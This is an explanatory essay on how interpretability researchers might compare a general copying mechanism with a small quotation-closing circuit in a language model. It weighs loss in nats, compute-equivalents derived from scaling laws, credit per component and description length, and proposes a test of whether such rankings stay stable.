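Suppose a researcher has shown that a copying mechanism does the same job in code, contracts and novels, and has also mapped a small circuit that closes quotation marks. If a description recovers 60% of the copying mechanism's effect and 90% of the quotation circuit's, we still can't tell which of the two explains more of the model, because the percentages are shares of different totals.

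To compare a general mechanism with a task circuit fairly, a researcher would have to measure both in the same model, on the same text, with the same output measure and the same replacement for whatever they remove. The unit would have to mean the same thing for a mechanism that acts often and one that acts rarely. If the two share an attention head, the comparison should not count the head's full effect toward both.

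We can try out the candidate scales on a hypothetical model with a loss of 3.00 nats on text like its training data.

| Assumed quantity | Copying mechanism | Quotation circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens where it acts | 10% | 0.01% |
| Loss saved on those tokens | 0.5 nats | 2 nats |
| Recovered fraction of its description | 60% | 90% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 20 | 2 |
| Connections between neurons or channels | 10,000 | 9 |

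The two sizes for the quotation circuit are those of the string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found. Every other number is an assumption.

### Nats on the training text

Multiplying the first three rows gives the loss that each description accounts for, averaged over all tokens:

copying mechanism: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03 nats

quotation circuit: 0.0001 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.00018 nats

On this scale the copying mechanism is ahead by a factor of 167.

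In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the Anthropic team applied the same unit to single connections. Their model has one layer, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder, a network that computes nearly the same output from 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, and added a correction so that the model's predictions stayed exactly the same. They then calculated how strongly each token, position and feature acts directly on each thing it can influence, and called these strengths virtual weights. One, for example, runs from the current token "IN" to the logit for "E". Because the model has no step that rescales the residual stream, every virtual weight is a fixed product of the model's matrices. There are about 331 million virtual weights in total.

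The team gave virtual weights two scores. Effectiveness estimates the KL divergence that removing the weight would cause:

effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of Var(a)

Here a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to each token's logit, and the variance counts each token in proportion to the probability the model gives it. This is a Fisher estimate, meaning that it uses a standard approximation for how far a probability distribution moves when its inputs change slightly. A weight that raised all logits equally would score zero, which is correct, because the probabilities would not change. For a weight that feeds only one logit, the formula becomes:

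effectiveness = ½ × average of p × (1 − p) × a²

where p is the probability of that logit's token.

Helpfulness is the loss saved by a single weight, averaged over the text.

Suppose a weight adds 0.2 to the logit of a token the model gives a 10% probability. Its effectiveness is ½ × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2², or 0.0018 nats. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.182 nats if that token comes next and lowers it by 0.018 nats if another token does. The weight therefore helps on average if the token comes next more than about 9% of the time in such places. If it comes next exactly 10% of the time, as the model predicts, the weight's helpfulness is 0.0017 nats, almost the same as its effectiveness. The two scores are close when the model's probabilities are accurate, but can differ sharply otherwise.

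Effectiveness takes little enough compute to calculate that the team did so for every virtual weight, using about 537 million tokens. They then deleted weights, starting with the least effective. Deleting 45% of them raised the loss on held-out text by 0.00015 nats, deleting 70% raised it by about 0.01, and deleting 85% by 0.07. Deleting weights in order of their raw size did much more damage. But when the team kept only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, the model performed far worse.

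Measuring helpfulness takes far more compute, so the team estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 weights, on a billion tokens. Of these, 47.6% helped on average, most of them very slightly. By the team's estimate, 2.43% of all the weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. The 2.43% figure depends on only about 190 sampled weights. Although 2.43% is a small share, it amounts to about 8 million of the 331 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The 90% is a share of effects measured one weight at a time. The team did not run a model that kept only the most helpful weights, and they expect removing many weights together to have effects that the separate scores do not predict.

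Their figures allow a rough check on how closely the weights' separate effects add up to their combined effect. Uniform guessing over the model's 4,096 tokens would give a loss of 8.32 nats, and the trained model's loss is 3.38, so the weights together lower the loss by 4.94 nats. In the sample, the helpful weights lower it by 0.000144 nats in total and the harmful ones raise it by 0.000011. Scaling up to all 331 million weights gives a net reduction of about 5.7 nats, or 115% of the actual reduction. Some excess is expected, because interdependent weights, such as one that directs a head's attention and one that determines what the head writes, can each be credited with the same reduction. But a few weights dominate the sample, so chance could also explain the difference. Total effectiveness, which does not depend on sampling, comes to 5.2 nats.

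The nat therefore works as a common unit even for very small parts of this model, but the method will be hard to extend. The team write that their scores "do not scale nicely to frontier models", except for weights that act directly on the logits. Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of computation even in this model. The team chose a one-layer model partly because its inputs and outputs are tokens, which need no interpretation, while deeper models also have many internal connections between features. A one-layer model also cannot contain an ordinary induction head, so the experiment could not compare induction with a task circuit. The team suspect that a better score would not make this model's list of weights short. They would rather look for different units of analysis, for example by grouping tokens by language or part of speech.

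Results on this scale also depend on the choice of text. In the invented example, the quotation circuit would match the copying mechanism if a string closed at one token in 60. On a collection of configuration files where a string closes at one token in 40, the circuit's description would account for 0.045 nats, more than the copying mechanism, assuming that copying still saved as much as before.

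### Training compute

Few people have a feel for what 0.01 nats is worth. Gao and colleagues, who tested the GPT-4 autoencoder, therefore converted its loss into the training compute that would produce a model equally good at prediction. The conversion requires a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.05 when they chose the best model size for each budget. If removing a mechanism raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.01 nats, then:

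share of compute left = (3.00 / 3.01)^(1/0.05) = (3.00 / 3.01)^20 = 0.936

The model without the mechanism predicts as well as one trained with about 6% less compute. The exponent is so small that a third of a percent change in loss corresponds to a percentage change in compute about twenty times as large.

Raising the loss by the 0.03 nats that the copying description accounts for would be like losing 18% of training compute, and raising it by the quotation circuit's 0.00018 nats would be like losing 0.12%. This conversion can change the ranking of two mechanisms only if they are in different models, because within one model a larger rise in loss always corresponds to a larger loss of compute.

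The 6% assumes that loss could fall all the way to zero given enough compute. It cannot, because people's next words are partly unpredictable, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the trend must flatten out eventually. Later scaling laws add a floor, called the irreducible loss:

loss = floor + constant × compute^(−γ)

share of compute left = [(loss before − floor) / (loss after − floor)]^(1/γ)

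If a floor is added, the exponent must be refitted too. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can shrink a fitted exponent to less than half its correct value. Adding a floor of 1.82 nats while keeping the exponent at 0.05 would raise the 6% to 15%, but that increase would be an artefact of combining one law's floor with another's exponent.

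Published fits that include a floor give a more consistent picture. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted a law to more than 400 training runs when they developed the model Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of those runs from a chart and found that the original fit was poor, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their floor is 1.82 nats, compared with 1.69 in the original. Both laws have separate exponents for model size (α) and amount of data (β). If developers divide compute between the two in the best way, the exponent for compute is:

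γ = α × β / (α + β)

This gives 0.178 for the new fit and 0.155 for the original. The table shows the share of training compute that a rise of 0.01 nats would cancel:

| Scaling law | Loss rises from 3.00 to 3.01 | Loss rises from 2.00 to 2.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No floor, exponent 0.05 | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| Floor 1.69, exponent 0.155 | 4.8% | 19% |
| Floor 1.82, exponent 0.178 | 4.6% | 26% |

The laws come from different text and tokenizers, so the table only illustrates how they behave. At a loss of 3.00 nats the floor hardly matters, because the larger exponent offsets it. It matters a great deal for the best models, whose losses are closest to it. A mechanism that saves 0.01 nats in a strong model could be worth several times as much compute as one that saves the same amount in a weak model, but the exact multiple depends on the floor, which nobody can observe directly.

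Fitting a scaling law adds more uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for laws that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the laws produced by the standard fitting procedure. At 300 times the largest training run, these laws gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. This is less of a problem when a mechanism is removed, because removal moves the loss back towards levels that models trained with less compute have already reached. A researcher who has those models can interpolate between them instead of extrapolating.

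A researcher can also avoid fitted laws by using the model's own training record. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* breaks the weight matrices of a four-layer model into thousands of simple pieces and runs the model with various pieces left out. It then reports how much of the original training run the model had completed when it first reached the same loss:

| Loss of the altered model (the original's is 2.71) | Compute recovered, from the training record | Compute recovered, by the law without a floor |
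|---|---|---|
| 2.72 nats | 82.4% | 93% |
| 2.84 nats | 26.9% | 39% |
| 3.02 nats | 8.0% | 11% |

Rounding could explain part of the difference in the top row. A more general reason is that the two columns are based on different models trained with less compute. The formula column is based on a smaller model, sized to suit the reduced compute, while the training-record column is based on a model of the same size stopped early. Small models improve very slowly late in training, so even a slight rise in loss is equivalent to undoing a large part of the run. The researchers caution that comparing these percentages between models assumes that developers trained both about equally efficiently.

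### Credit for size

Dividing by size favours mechanisms that achieve a lot with few parts, but the ranking can depend on the unit of size. In the invented example, the copying description accounts for 0.0015 nats per head or MLP block and the quotation description for 0.00009, so copying scores about 17 times higher. If the researcher counts connections instead, copying accounts for 0.000003 nats per connection and quotation for 0.00002, so quotation scores nearly 7 times higher.

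Even the number of connections depends on how they are counted. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the real quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses nine. Counting all 41 would cut the circuit's lead over the copying mechanism to a factor of about 1.5. The benchmark described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* compares circuits made of different units using a convention that counts a whole component as all of its outgoing connections, and a single neuron as a small fraction of each of them.

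Circuit sizes from real experiments vary just as widely. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports circuits with 0.4% of the model's nodes for name completion, 5.5% for choosing a larger number and 31.3% for completing a program's documentation. Wang and colleagues' circuit for name completion has 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, or 18%. Credit per part for name completion could therefore differ by a factor of about 45 between the two circuits, mostly because the researchers divided the model differently.

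Credit per head or per connection also depends on the model's design. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit in six models. The circuits were concentrated in one or two heads in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, but were spread over many heads in models of similar size where each head has its own. For the same tasks, circuits in ordinary models were about 16 times larger than in the sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained, so credit per connection would be about 16 times higher in the sparse models. Such a score reflects how compactly a model stores a mechanism at least as much as what the mechanism contributes.

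One could instead measure the length of the explanation. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, divide the cost of explaining a model into two parts:

total description length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to match the model

A good explanation is short and leaves little to correct. We can apply this to the invented mechanisms by counting each nat that a description accounts for as 1.44 bits of correction saved. Over a million tokens, the copying description saves about 43,000 bits and the quotation description about 260. If the researcher describes each mechanism by listing its connections, each connection takes 20 bits, which is enough to pick one out of a million. The copying list is then 200,000 bits long, far more than it saves. The quotation list is 180 bits long, about 80 fewer than it saves.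 Over ten million tokens, the copying list also saves more bits than it takes.

Now suppose the researcher can state either mechanism as a plain-language rule in 300 bits. Copying then saves a net total of about 43,000 bits over the same million tokens, while the quotation rule takes 40 bits more to state than it saves. The ranking has reversed again, this time because of how the researcher chose to write the explanation. The plain-language version is shorter only for a reader who already knows what attention heads do. Gauderis and colleagues concede that the length of an explanation depends on the recipient's goals, prior knowledge and abilities. They recommend fixing how accurate an explanation must be and then looking for the shortest one, and they replace human judgements of length with a measure based on the model's structure.

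*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also found no principled way to measure how simple a piece of computation is. It compared its pieces with transcoder features under three definitions of size, and its pieces did better under all three. Their overall lead disappeared when the researchers trained both kinds on the same objectives.

They also describe how a search for small explanations can go wrong. One could invent a separate component for every text in a dataset and choose its weights so that it reproduces the model's output on that text. Every explanation would then need only one component, but the components would have nothing to do with how the model works. To rule this out, the researchers require that the components that are unimportant on a given text can be switched on or off there, in any combination, without changing the output. If that holds, explanations of separate behaviours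 can be combined. Their own components only partly meet the requirement. When an algorithm spent 20 steps searching for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant components, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats, and after 320 steps it was 40 nats.

### A profile instead of a score

If researchers report frequency, effect where active, recovered fraction and effect on named tasks separately, readers can build whichever scale they need. Multiplying the first three gives the number of nats accounted for. Readers interested in a different kind of text can substitute the frequency for that text, although the effect where active may also change.

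The effect on named tasks requires new experiments. These invented results show the fall in accuracy after each removal:

| What the researcher removes | Closing a string | Continuing a repeated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Copying mechanism | 3 points | 70 points |
| Quotation circuit | 45 points | 0 points |
| Both | 46 points | 70 points |

The top two rows show that each mechanism matters mainly to its own task. The bottom row, where both are removed, helps detect overlap between them. On strings, the separate accuracy drops add up to 48 points and the joint drop is 46, so either the mechanisms overlap slightly or accuracy is close to chance. Reporting joint removals avoids dividing the overlap between the mechanisms, which a Shapley value would do.

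A profile also needs a definition of "active". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* defines it in two ways, by whether the output depends on a piece and by how strongly the piece responds to its input. A piece can respond strongly and still not affect the output if later parts of the model suppress its effect. For a profile of loss, it would be practical to count a mechanism as active on every token where removing it changes the loss by more than a threshold, such as 0.1 nats, in either direction. A higher threshold lowers the frequency and raises the average effect. Multiplying the two still gives nearly the full saving if the excluded tokens contribute little, which the researcher can check.

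Some of these choices have no neutral answer. Like the two faithfulness scores that Mueller and colleagues use, a profile can serve more than one aim, but it also makes it easier for researchers to emphasise whichever number looks best. They should therefore choose the tasks and the threshold before seeing the results.

### Where the order changes

The table gives the results for the invented pair. It lists the nats that each description accounts for and those nats converted to compute.

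| Scale | Copying mechanism | Quotation circuit | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nats per token, training text | 0.03 | 0.00018 | Copying |
| Nats per token, configuration files | 0.03 | 0.045 | Quotation |
| Training compute, no floor | 18% | 0.12% | Copying |
| Training compute, floor of 1.82 nats | 13% | 0.09% | Copying |
| Nats per head or MLP block | 0.0015 | 0.00009 | Copying |
| Nats per connection | 0.000003 | 0.00002 | Quotation |
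| Net bits saved over a million tokens, listing connections | −157,000 | 80 | Quotation |
| Net bits saved over a million tokens, rule in plain language | 43,000 | −40 | Copying |
| Recovered fraction | 60% | 90% | Quotation |
| Loss saved where active | 0.5 nats | 2 nats | Quotation |

Nats on the training text are useful for measuring how much of a model's general ability to predict text researchers have accounted for, or for choosing which large mechanism to study next. Compute is useful for comparing whole replacement models, such as two autoencoders, because it shows how much ability each one loses, but it adds little when both mechanisms are in the same model. Credit for size helps researchers with limited time decide which mechanism to work on, as long as the unit of size reflects the work involved. Someone investigating a dangerous behaviour needs the profile, because the behaviour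 may be too rare for its mechanism to noticeably affect any average.

### Testing whether a ranking is stable

Nobody can tell from an invented pair how often real rankings would change. To find out, a team could take an open model whose training text is public and choose about 30 mechanisms in advance, some general and some specific to a task. They would then:

1. Measure the loss saved and the recovered fraction for each mechanism on several kinds of text, including a sample of the training data.
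2. Repeat the measurements with zeros, averages and outputs from other texts as replacements.
3. Remove each mechanism from the full model, and also from a model that already lacks a random half of the other mechanisms, to see how much interactions matter.
4. Calculate credit for size in heads and MLP blocks, in neurons and in connections.
5. Do the same for random sets of parts of matching size, and for copies of the model trained from different random seeds.

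For every pair of mechanisms, the team would record how often one ranks above the other across all these conditions. They could safely report an order that holds in at least 95% of them. Based on earlier results, a 167-fold lead in nats on any one kind of text would probably hold despite a distortion as large as the ninefold gap between zero and optimal ablation in the name-completion task, while a sevenfold lead per connection might not.

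The random seeds may be the most informative condition. If a mechanism ranks high in a model trained from one seed and low in the same kind of model trained from another, and both predict equally well, then its rank is specific to the training run. Changing the scale would not make the ranking hold for that kind of model in general.
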